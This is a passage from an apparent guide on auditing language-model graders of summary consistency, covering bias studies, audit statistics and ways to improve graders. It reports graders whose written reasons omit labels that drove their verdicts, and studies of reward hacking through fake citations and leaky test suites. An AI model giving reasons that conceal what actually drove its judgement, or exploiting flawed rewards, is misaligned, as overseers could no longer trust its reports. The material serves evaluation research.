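In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. The texts were 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A made-up label stated, for example, that one text was from 2025 and the other from 1950. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled as from 2025, and 42% when it was labelled as from 1950. Neither model mentioned a label in any of its reasons.

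In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six graders and more kinds of label. The table gives some of the results. The change in choice is the percentage-point difference in how often the grader chose the first text under the two arrangements of the labels.

| Grader | Labels | Texts | Change in choice | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
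| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | 3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Black or white author | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |

Most graders left out a label that had strongly affected their choices. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B often mentioned the date or the author's education when judging factual answers, but rarely when judging stories. They also mentioned the author's ethnicity in many of their reasons, although it had almost no overall effect on their choices. Neither mentioning a label nor omitting it is therefore a reliable sign of whether it influenced the choice. Ethnicity could still have changed individual choices in opposite directions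 that cancelled out in the overall figures.

The prompt may have encouraged these omissions. Its instructions were to consider correctness and clarity, and to give the choice first and then a brief reason. A grader that followed them would have had little reason to mention the label. Even so, a user reading the reasons to look for bias would have missed most of it. The same problem would arise with a yes-bias, since a grader that answers "yes" because of the question's wording will still write about the article and the summary.

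All the open models in these two studies have at least 27 billion parameters. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five smaller models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In most of the experiments, each grader compared two paraphrases of the same content, both written by the same model, so there was no good reason to prefer either. Labels attributed one to a language model and the other to older summarising software.

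In one test, the researchers showed the graders false labels, then revealed the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, the graders changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after this correction, though the summaries had not changed. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made little difference (76% to 82%). When the prompt made them first write notes quoting the relevant passages, then score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

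Part of this stability may come from ties. Without labels, the graders that quoted first called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, and a grader that calls a pair equal has less to revise. But with the list of criteria, the graders also called 71% to 84% of the pairs equal and still changed most of their verdicts once the labels were corrected, so quoting first probably helped in some other way too. The study reports no confidence intervals. It also tested whether verdicts were stable, not whether the graders found errors, and a grader could quote an article accurately and still miss a wrong number.

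Tapwal and colleagues also report that labels led the graders to rewrite their reasons even when the verdict stayed the same. They measured the difference between two justifications as

difference = (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

where cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts and ranges from −1 to 1. The reported differences of 0.75 to 0.81 would require a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower, which is implausible for two texts about the same pair of summaries. The wording probably did change, but these figures are not a reliable guide to how much.

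### Editing the reasons

Another test changes only the reasons. In *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025), three open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters first listed the errors in a text, giving the faulty words, an explanation and a severity from 1 to 5 for each error. The models then gave the text an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers edited the list and had the models generate the score again. If the score depended on the list, it should change too.

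The table shows how often it changed on QAGS, a set of 474 news summaries labeled for factual consistency. The "critical error" was an invented entry that marked the whole summary as bad and had the highest severity.

| Edit to the list | Nemotron 70B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error removed | 37% | 35% | 34% |
| Two errors removed | 36% | 80% | 50% |
| One error added | 19% | 36% | 20% |
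| Critical error added | 51% | 47% | 24% |

Removing an error left the score unchanged about two thirds of the time. Even the critical error left it unchanged in about half the cases for two models and three quarters for the third. Some of these scores were already at the minimum, so they could not fall. On the three test sets, removing errors typically lowered the score in 1% to 3% of cases, and in up to 18% for some combinations of model and quality.

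Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the lists are often unfaithful, meaning that they do not reflect how the model arrived at the score. But the models could still read the article and the summary when they generated the new score. A good grader should ignore an invented error and still penalise a real one deleted from the list. The experiment can't fully separate this sensible behaviour from a failure to use the list. Either way, a user can't assume that the listed errors account for the score.

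Calculating the score from the list would guarantee the connection. Terentowicz and colleagues point to TIGERScore, an earlier grader that adds up penalties for the errors it finds, though its scores match human judgements less well. A consistency check could similarly reject any summary with at least one listed error, but the list could still be false or incomplete.

The researchers had to exclude texts in which the model found no errors, because there was nothing to edit. Their results therefore do not show why the model judges a text to be free of errors.

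### What a reader can check

A justification is most useful when it directs a reader to a particular passage. If it points out that the summary mentions five supports and the article mentions two, the reader can compare the two sentences and reject the summary. This conflict makes the summary inconsistent whether or not it produced the grader's verdict. The cause of the verdict matters when a team wants to correct a grader's bias or predict how it will judge other summaries.

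| Part of the justification | How to check it | What the check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation | Search the source for the exact words | The passage exists, but may not support the summary |
| A conflict between summary and source | Compare the two passages | One real conflict makes the summary inconsistent |
| A claim that the source omits a detail | Search the whole source, including for paraphrases | One supporting passage refutes the claim |
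| A claim that the source supports everything | Compare every detail with the source | The claim holds only if every detail passes |
| General praise, such as "accurate and faithful" | There is nothing specific to check | Nothing |

Reasons for passing a summary are harder to check than reasons for rejecting it, because one verified error confirms a rejection, while a pass is correct only if the source supports every detail. The short Harwick summary has at least five details: who voted, what they barred, which bridge it was, who found the cracks and how many supports had them. A justification could quote the article accurately on the first four and not mention the number of supports, which the summary gets wrong. To confirm the pass, a reader would have to check every detail, which is the work the grader was meant to spare them.

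When Laban and colleagues used GPT-4's rejections to find wrong labels in AggreFact, the annotator could start from the error GPT-4 had described. They note that when a model labels a summary consistent, someone still has to check the summary by hand.

A team can make a passing verdict easier to check by requiring the grader to quote the source for each detail in the summary. A program can then search the source for each quotation, which would have exposed LLaMA-13B's misquotation. If the program can't find one, that is a good reason to send the summary to a person. Quotations that do appear in the source still need to be compared with the summary, because a grader could cite "cracks in two of the bridge's supports" as evidence that five supports had cracks.

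## How to audit a grader before relying on it

To find out how often a grader's verdicts are wrong, a team has to compare them with careful human labels on its own summaries. The reasons a grader gives cannot replace this comparison. Neither can published scores, because a grader can do well on one task and badly on another. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ranked 21 graders on several tests. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, but 20th at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

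### Label a sample

The sample should consist of summaries generated by the team's own summariser from the team's documents. Annotators should label the summaries without seeing the grader's verdicts, which could influence their labels. They should also check each sentence separately, because people tend to pass summaries that are mostly right.

A team should also choose annotators who apply the standard it wants the grader to meet. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one grader's scores with two sets of human ratings of the same 1,600 summaries. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, because their combined ratings were reliable. They seem to have applied a different standard from the experts.

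The audit sample needs enough faulty summaries, because the false acceptance rate is calculated only from them. If 10% of a system's summaries are faulty, a random sample of 200 will contain about 20 faulty ones. If the grader passes 4 of those 20, the estimated false acceptance rate is 20%, but its 95% interval runs from 8% to 42%. At the same rate, the interval would be 13% to 29% with 100 faulty summaries and 16% to 24% with 400.

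To find faulty summaries faster, a team can label every summary that the grader rejects and a random tenth of those it passes. Each passed summary in the sample then has to count ten times in the calculations. If the team labelled only the rejections, it would miss every false acceptance.

Many of a grader's passes can be wrong if nothing rechecks them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a program checked whether citations were real, and a language model re-examined the ones the program had not confirmed. When the language model overruled the program and accepted a citation, it was right in 43 of 45 hand-checked cases. The language model never saw the citations the program had accepted, and the program was right about only 12 of 20 of those.

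### Fix the prompt and the rule for unreadable replies

Before measuring anything, the team should choose the model version, the prompt, the temperature and how to handle documents that are too long, and then keep them fixed. If it changes the prompt after seeing the results, it needs newly labeled examples for the final measurement, because the new prompt may just happen to suit the original sample. Collot and colleagues give the same advice for choosing the score above which a grader passes a text.

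Some replies will contain no usable verdict. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, collected about 193,000 verdicts from 14 graders and could not use 9.7% of them at first, because parts of the reply were missing or did not match the text under review. The audit should treat such replies as the finished system will, so they count as rejections if the system will send them to a person. The team should also report the share of unusable replies separately, because a grader that often replies in the wrong format needs a different fix from one that misses errors.

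### Measure both acceptance rates

The team can now calculate the correct acceptance rate and the false acceptance rate. Each needs an interval, for which Wilson's formula works well even in small samples. For a rate p measured on n summaries, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

J also needs an interval. If a is the correct acceptance rate on n₁ consistent summaries and f is the false acceptance rate on n₀ faulty ones, then

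standard error of J = √(a(1 − a)/n₁ + f(1 − f)/n₀)

Suppose a grader passes 180 of 200 consistent summaries and 40 of 200 faulty ones. Its J is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, with a standard error of 0.035, so the interval is about 0.63 to 0.77. With only 20 faulty summaries and the same rates, the interval would be 0.52 to 0.88.

### Reverse the question

The grader should judge the same summaries again with a question whose "yes" means the opposite. The two answers can combine in four ways:

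| "Does the article support every statement?" | "Does the summary contain anything the article does not support?" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Passes the summary both times |
| No | Yes | Rejects the summary both times |
| Yes | Yes | Contradicts itself, perhaps from a yes-bias |
| No | No | Contradicts itself, perhaps from a bias towards "no" |

If many faulty summaries fall in the "Yes, No" row, rewording the question will not help much. If many summaries fall in the "Yes, Yes" row, the pass rate depends on the wording, so the original figures are a poor measure of the summaries' consistency. The team could pass a summary only when both answers support it, but would then have to measure this combined rule's acceptance rates.

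*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests graders with layout changes and paraphrases, neither of which should alter a verdict.

### Repeat the runs

Running the same prompt several times shows how much a verdict depends on chance. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at a temperature of 0, with caching turned off so that the model generates each reply afresh. If verdicts change between runs, as they often did for the 13-billion-parameter models that Tang and colleagues tested, the intervals around acceptance rates from a single run are too narrow.

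Stable verdicts can still be wrong, since a grader that passes everything would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen3 8B was the most repeatable grader in Norman and colleagues' consistency test, with an agreement of 0.992 between runs, where 1 is perfect. But when choosing between two answers, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, although each pair appeared in both orders. On a harder test of correctness, swapping the order changed 37% of its verdicts.

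### Plant known errors

Planted errors show which kinds of mistake a grader misses. Altering the summary to plant an error may leave traces of style that give it away. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) alters the source instead. Its method was designed for graders that check answers against retrieved passages. A language model picks one value that appears in both the answer and the passages, then rewrites every passage that states or implies it, so that the passages no longer support the unchanged answer.

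For the Harwick summary, the team would change the source to say that engineers had found cracks in five supports. The summary mentions two, so it would become inconsistent even though its wording stayed the same. *Eval-Pair Matrix* also checks that the new value is the same type as the old one and that a faithful answer would have to change. A person should confirm this for summaries, especially where the source mentions the value more than once.

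Each original and its altered version form a pair. A grader that can tell them apart passes the original and rejects the altered version. J for planted errors is the share of pairs with this result minus the share with the opposite result. The team can calculate J separately for numbers, names and negations. It should keep these results separate from the false acceptance rate on its own summaries, because natural errors may be harder to spot.

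### Why raw agreement misleads

Many teams audit a grader only by measuring how often its verdicts match human labels. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* reports 96% agreement for its checking system, but notes that this figure could not distinguish the system from one that called every citation real.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

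Take the weak, lenient grader from the earlier scoring example, which passes 76 of 80 consistent summaries and 15 of 20 inconsistent ones, and so agrees with the labels in 81 cases out of 100. It passes 91% of the summaries, and the labels pass 80%. If the two were unrelated, both would pass a summary 0.91 × 0.80 = 72.8% of the time and both would reject it 0.09 × 0.20 = 1.8% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 74.6%, and

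κ = (0.81 − 0.746) ÷ (1 − 0.746) = 0.25

A grader can have a seemingly good agreement of 81% and a poor kappa of 0.25. Kappa is also flawed because it depends on the share of faulty summaries in the sample, as Collot and colleagues point out. The table shows the same grader, with the same two acceptance rates, on three samples.

| Consistent summaries in the sample | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | κ | J |
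|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 81.0% | 74.6% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 98% | 93.6% | 92.8% | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Raw agreement rises from 60% to 94% even though the grader is no better. J stays the same, so it is better for comparing audits. Kappa is still useful for interpreting published results that omit the two acceptance rates.

Norman and colleagues measured the gap between raw agreement and kappa. Their 21 graders, from nine providers, included leading models of early 2026 and produced about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a test in which people compared chatbot answers, raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than kappa (multiplied by 100) for every grader. The best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, while Qwen3 8B had 81.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.41.

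Chance agreement cannot explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. If the test's three labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The reported kappas are much lower, probably because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa includes them. On the other two tests, the average gaps were about 24 and 10 points. The gap therefore varies by test, so a team cannot subtract a standard amount from a published agreement figure.

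### Correcting a pass rate

Once a team knows both acceptance rates, it can work back from a system's pass rate to the share of its summaries that are really consistent. The passes include consistent summaries and false acceptances, so

observed pass rate = true rate × correct acceptance rate + (1 − true rate) × false acceptance rate

Rearranging this gives

true rate = (observed pass rate − false acceptance rate) ÷ J

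Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

Consider a very lenient grader that passes 95% of consistent summaries and 90% of inconsistent ones, so that its J is 0.05. It judges two systems:

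| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that are consistent | 80% | 60% |
| Pass rate | 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 90% = 94% | 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 90% = 93% |
| Corrected rate | (0.94 − 0.90) ÷ 0.05 = 80% | (0.93 − 0.90) ÷ 0.05 = 60% |

The correction recovers the true difference of 20 points from a difference of 1 point. But it also multiplies random error by 20. If the grader judges 1,000 summaries from each system, the standard error of the difference between the pass rates is

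√(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 1,000 + 0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 1,000) = 0.011

Dividing by 0.05 gives 0.22, so the corrected difference is 20 points with a standard error of 22 points. The 95% interval runs from −23 to +63 points, so the team could not tell which system was better even if it knew both acceptance rates exactly. To reduce the standard error to 5 points, it would need about 19,000 summaries from each system. A grader that passed 90% of consistent and 20% of inconsistent summaries would reduce the standard error to 3 points with the original 1,000 summaries per system.

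In practice the acceptance rates are estimates too. With 200 labelled summaries of each kind, the lenient grader's J of 0.05 would have a standard error of 0.026, so its 95% confidence interval would just include 0, the value at which the formula divides by zero. Narrowing the interval would require more human labels, since more grader verdicts on unlabelled summaries would not improve the estimate of J.

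It may be better to drop the grader and rely on the labels. If people label 200 random summaries from System A, the share they find consistent has a standard error of only 2.8 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected grader does better than the same number of human labels used directly. By their formula, a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad items and can judge an unlimited number of them needs a J of at least 0.71 when half the items are good, and 0.78 when 80% are. None of the seven graders they tested on people's votes between chatbot answers met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier test.

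With a good grader, the correction is practical. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. On hand-labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. This gives a J of 0.84, so the correction multiplied errors by only about 1.2. The study applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. Some were pairs of human reviewers' comments, which the labelled set did not include, so correcting their results required assuming the same error rates.

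### Fourteen lenient graders

Jain and colleagues tested larger models than Llama 2-Chat 7B on a different task and found that they also had difficulty recognizing faulty work. Fourteen language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote feedback to help high-school students fix 366 incorrect Python programs. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

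Most graders passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A grader at exactly those limits would have a J of 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but passed the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). The graders' overall accuracy looked high because so little of the feedback was invalid.

The researchers compared three ways to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid: single graders, votes among all 14 graders, and a regression. The regression has 42 unknowns, made up of each writer's share of valid feedback and each grader's two acceptance rates, and it estimates the values that best explain the 196 observed pass rates. It applies the correction formula to many graders and writers at once, with human labels for some writers to anchor the estimates. The table gives the error in the estimated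 share, in percentage points.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing unreadable replies | 4.8 |
| Rejection if any four graders object, after the same repairs | 2.8 |
| Regression without human labels | 15.8 |
| Regression with labels for five writers | 1.2 |

Majority voting rejected only 19% of the faulty feedback. Letting any four graders veto an item raised this to 31%. Neither rule could catch the 26% of invalid items that all 14 graders missed. The threshold of four came from the labelled data, so the veto rule needed human labels too.

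The regression's advantage is smaller than it looks in the table. Its error of 1.2 points is an average over six trials, each with a different writer left out, while the voting figures are the largest error among the six writers. The writers were also similar, with 86.5% to 95.4% of their feedback valid. Estimating each writer's share of valid feedback as the average of the other five would have given a mean error of 2.3 points without a grader. The comparison still supports using labels, because without them the regression did worse than the repaired votes. Labelling the feedback of the five additional models took about 200 hours.

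### When to trust a corrected estimate

The regression and the correction formula both assume that a grader's acceptance rates are the same for every system it judges. Zhou and colleagues found that graders miss more errors by strong writers than by weak ones, so the assumption is doubtful. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B answered exam questions with known answers, and Mistral Large graded them. The table shows Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

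| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, same acceptance rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, separate acceptance rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw pass rates favoured Qwen, and the correction widened Qwen's apparent lead. When both models are assigned the same acceptance rates, the false acceptance rate cancels out of the difference between them, and the correction only divides that difference by J. The shared J was apparently Qwen's 0.38, since −12.7 ÷ 0.38 is about −33. For Gemma's answers, J was only 0.09. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to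 use.

PPI++ was the most reliable method overall. It starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

estimate = true rate in the labelled sample + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled items − pass rate on labelled items)

PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader is uninformative, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the labels. For the lenient grader with a J of 0.05 and a system that is 80% consistent, λ would be about 0.14, and the grader's verdicts would reduce the variance by less than 1%. PPI++ needs new labels for every system, and in biology it still overstated Gemma's lead.

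Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a corrected comparison. In biology the difference was large and clearly not zero, so the check flagged the problem. In maths the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still gave an overconfident result in Qwen's favour. A comparison that fails these checks can be ruled out, but one that passes may still be unsound.

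The correction formula has one advantage over PPI++. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid when the share of faulty items changes, as long as the acceptance rates stay the same. A team monitoring one summariser over time could therefore reuse its labels for a while. For cases where labels are very scarce, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, and keeps the error rates within a range that the labels make plausible. This adds some bias but makes the estimate steadier. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when the method treated the grader's more and less confident verdicts separately.

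### Absolute scores

How good a grader has to be depends on its use. A team that wants to state what share of its summaries are consistent needs to know accurately how often the grader passes consistent summaries and how often it passes inconsistent ones. The raw pass rate overstates the true share whenever that share is below P_+, the measure of leniency from the trivia study. For the grader that passes 95% of consistent summaries and 90% of inconsistent ones, P_+ is 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05) = 0.947, so the pass rate is too high for every system with fewer than about 95% consistent summaries.

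A lenient grader is most dangerous when a team uses its scores to decide whether to release a system. Suppose the team allows at most 10% faulty summaries and applies this limit to the grader's rejections. The grader rejects only 10% of faulty summaries, so a system that produced nothing but faulty summaries would still meet the limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit for the grader's error rates. This grader would reject 5.5% of all summaries from a system with exactly 10% faulty summaries, and 5% from a system with none. Telling the two systems apart would take a very large number of summaries.

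### Rankings of systems

To rank systems, a grader needs a J well above 0 and similar acceptance rates for all the systems, but its pass rates need not be correct. If both conditions hold, leniency alone does little harm, which is why the lenient graders in the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues could still rank systems that differed widely. A low J does more harm. With 1,000 summaries from each system, the lenient grader would rank System B above System A almost one time in five, even though the true difference is 20 points.

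Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in which a team chose one of three graders to rank five systems. Choosing the grader with the highest balanced accuracy found the best grader 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy. More labels helped, but the gains were small beyond about 1,000 to 2,000. The researchers assumed that each grader treated all systems alike, so the simulation did not cover failures like the one in biology.

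### Filtering and rewarding single summaries

A filter has to be right about individual summaries, and no correction can help because there is no average to correct. What counts is the share of passed summaries that are consistent:

true rate × correct acceptance rate ÷ observed pass rate

Before filtering, 80% of System A's summaries are consistent. Among the summaries the lenient grader accepts, the share is 0.80 × 0.95 ÷ 0.94 = 81%, which is hardly better. The grader that passes 90% of consistent and 20% of inconsistent summaries raises it to 95%. A low false acceptance rate therefore matters most for a filter, and a team that can do without some good summaries may prefer a strict grader.

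Writing more summaries until one passes does not raise this share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the share is an upper limit on success for any given task, however many attempts the system makes. Adding graders can even lower that limit, because graders tend to accept the same wrong answers.

Repeated attempts are riskiest on hard documents. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that the more attempts a model needed before a mathematics answer passed, the more likely the pass was false. Suppose a strict grader passes 95% of consistent summaries and only 2% of inconsistent ones. If 80% of the attempts to summarize a document are consistent, about 0.5% of the passes are false, but if only 3% are consistent, about 40% of the passes are false.

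Some teams instead have a grader score several texts and keep the best. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts with four replies each. The grader's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but choosing replies by those scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, and the correlation among replies to the same prompt was only 0.27. The grader also gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of replies. An audit for this use should therefore compare summaries of the same document.

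A team can also use verdicts as rewards when training a summariser. In the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), training improves a system if the grader's J is above 0, has no systematic effect at 0, and makes the system worse below 0. The speed of improvement is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the verdicts. By this formula, System A would at first improve about 12 times more slowly with the lenient grader than with a perfect one. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and added random errors to the rewards, the effect of training did switch from improvement to decline where J fell below 0.

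Moderate error rates may lower performance only slightly in this setting. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best score on programming tests was 0.89 when the reward had 5% false acceptances and 5% false rejections, and 0.87 with 30% of each. With 50% of each, where J is 0, the best score was 0.78. Most of these results come from a single run each.

Random errors are easier to tolerate than a real grader's errors, which recur on the same kinds of mistake. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with program tests whose naturally occurring gaps let some faulty programs pass. On average, training did not make the models exploit these gaps more, which is what the theory predicts when J is above 0. But close to half of the rewards given in error went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in certain tasks. A summariser trained with a grader that misses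 wrong numbers could improve on average while earning rewards for wrong numbers, so the team should track results for each kind of planted error throughout training.

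## What works better than asking a small chat model

A team whose small grader fails an audit can write a better prompt, let the model reason before it answers, switch to a specialised verifier, combine several graders, or send doubtful summaries to a larger model or a person. The later options generally cost more. Specialised verifiers give the largest gain for the money. Verifiers with 8 or 9 billion parameters now check short texts about as well as GPT-4o, but whole summaries and long documents are still hard for them.

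### Better prompts

In 2023 the Eval4NLP workshop ran a competition in which teams could change a model's prompt but not its parameters. *Little Giants* (Kotonya, Krishnasamy and colleagues, 2023) describes an entry that used orca_mini_v3_7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to score news summaries. The table shows the Kendall correlation between its scores and human scores on the development data. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

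| Prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Plain request for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.32 |
| Instructions written for human annotators, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.28 |
| Instructions written by another model, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.28 |
| The same kind of instructions and reasoning, with one worked example | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| Plain request with a very fine scale or verbal labels such as "Good" | −0.03 to −0.02 |

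The plain request did best, and asking for an explanation as well as a score gave poor results. The entry scored 0.44 on the final test, and the winner scored 0.50. These scores covered fluency, coherence and relevance as well as consistency, so they are only indirect evidence of how prompts affect consistency checking.

Prompting also helps some larger graders more than others. In another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) combined a scoring guide, step-by-step analysis and a second run with the two answers in reverse order. Agreement with people's choices between chatbot answers rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not statistically significant.

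Another approach is to ask for a list of errors instead of a verdict. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested this with four large models on 1,405 news summaries. The best model's lists had an F1 score of 0.67 against the human lists. The models did better when they reasoned before answering. Asking for a verdict first, and for errors only if the summary failed, generally made the results worse because the models passed too many faulty summaries at the first step.

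The models made two typical mistakes. They flagged details that were missing from the summary, even though the prompt limited the check to claims in the summary. They also accepted true facts that were not in the source, such as a politician's first name when only the surname appears in the article. The study did not include small models, which would probably produce less reliable lists.

### Checking sentence by sentence

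A grader can check each sentence separately and pass the summary only if every sentence passes. This follows the strict rule for consistency, but it gives the grader more chances to reject a good summary by mistake. Suppose a grader passes a supported sentence with probability a and an unsupported one with probability f, and its errors are independent. For a summary of n sentences, with one unsupported sentence if it is faulty,

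correct acceptance rate = aⁿ

false acceptance rate = aⁿ⁻¹ × f

J = aⁿ⁻¹ × (a − f)

Suppose a grader checks a five-sentence summary one sentence at a time and passes it only if it accepts every sentence. If it accepts 90% of consistent sentences (a = 0.90) and 30% of inconsistent ones (f = 0.30), it passes 59% of consistent summaries and 20% of those with one inconsistent sentence. The difference between the two rates, J, falls from 0.60 for single sentences to 0.39 for summaries. With a = 0.98, J falls only from 0.68 to 0.63, so the method suits graders that seldom reject a consistent sentence.

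Results on long texts fit this pattern. *LongNovel* (2026) tests graders on summaries of passages from novels, each passage about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. In one experiment, the grader checked each short piece of a summary against the most relevant part of the source. On sources of 64,000 tokens, this lowered DeepSeek-V3's balanced accuracy from 68% to 51%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 81% to 83%. *LongNovel* suggests that DeepSeek-V3 made more mistakes on individual pieces and that these accumulated. The same reasoning would explain why splitting summaries helped the stronger models in the earlier study by Xu, Su and colleagues but did not help Llama 2-Chat 7B.

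Splitting sentences further into single facts adds little. In *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 split texts from 12 datasets this way before ten models checked them, and the average scores changed by between −0.2 and +0.5 points. Most of the texts were already single sentences.

There is more room for improvement when judging whole summaries. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial system in which three models check the parts of a text separately. On 558 news summaries, most with several sentences, the system correctly judged 15 that one of its models had misjudged when it read the whole summary at once. In eight of these, reading one sentence at a time exposed a single wrong detail. AI agents did this analysis, and no person checked it. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system.

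### Letting the model reason first

Developers have trained many models released since 2025 to write out their reasoning before they answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit with three small Qwen3 models, which can run with or without this "thinking" mode. The models chose the better of two answers in RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Each pair appeared in both orders.

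The table shows averages over the four parts for the model with 4 billion parameters. Compute is relative to the plain prompt.

| Method | Accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Majority of several runs | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Scoring guide | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 89.7% | 1.8 |

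Thinking gave the largest gain. Worked examples used the most compute because the model has to process all of them for every verdict, and taking the majority verdict of several runs gave the smallest gain for the compute it used. The scoring guide and the reference answer gave smaller gains than thinking but used less compute, not counting the work of producing the reference. On the safety questions, the scoring guide did better than thinking (95% versus 88%).

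Thinking also raised the average accuracy of the two smaller models by about 10 points. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, still scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety, so reasoning could not make up for its limited ability. With thinking, it used 2.2 times as much compute as with the plain prompt, while the two larger models used less than twice as much.

RewardBench scores are weak evidence of how well a model checks summaries. The test gives the grader no source document to search, and the grader has to pick the better of two answers, so it cannot pass both. A model could improve greatly on this test and still accept most faulty summaries.

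The closest evidence on summaries comes from a much larger model. Si and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without thinking on four sets of summaries, two of news and two of conversations and meetings. With thinking, its average macro F1 rose from 72.4 to 84.6, while the cost over all 12 datasets in the study rose by only half. That gain is large enough to justify testing thinking on a small model.

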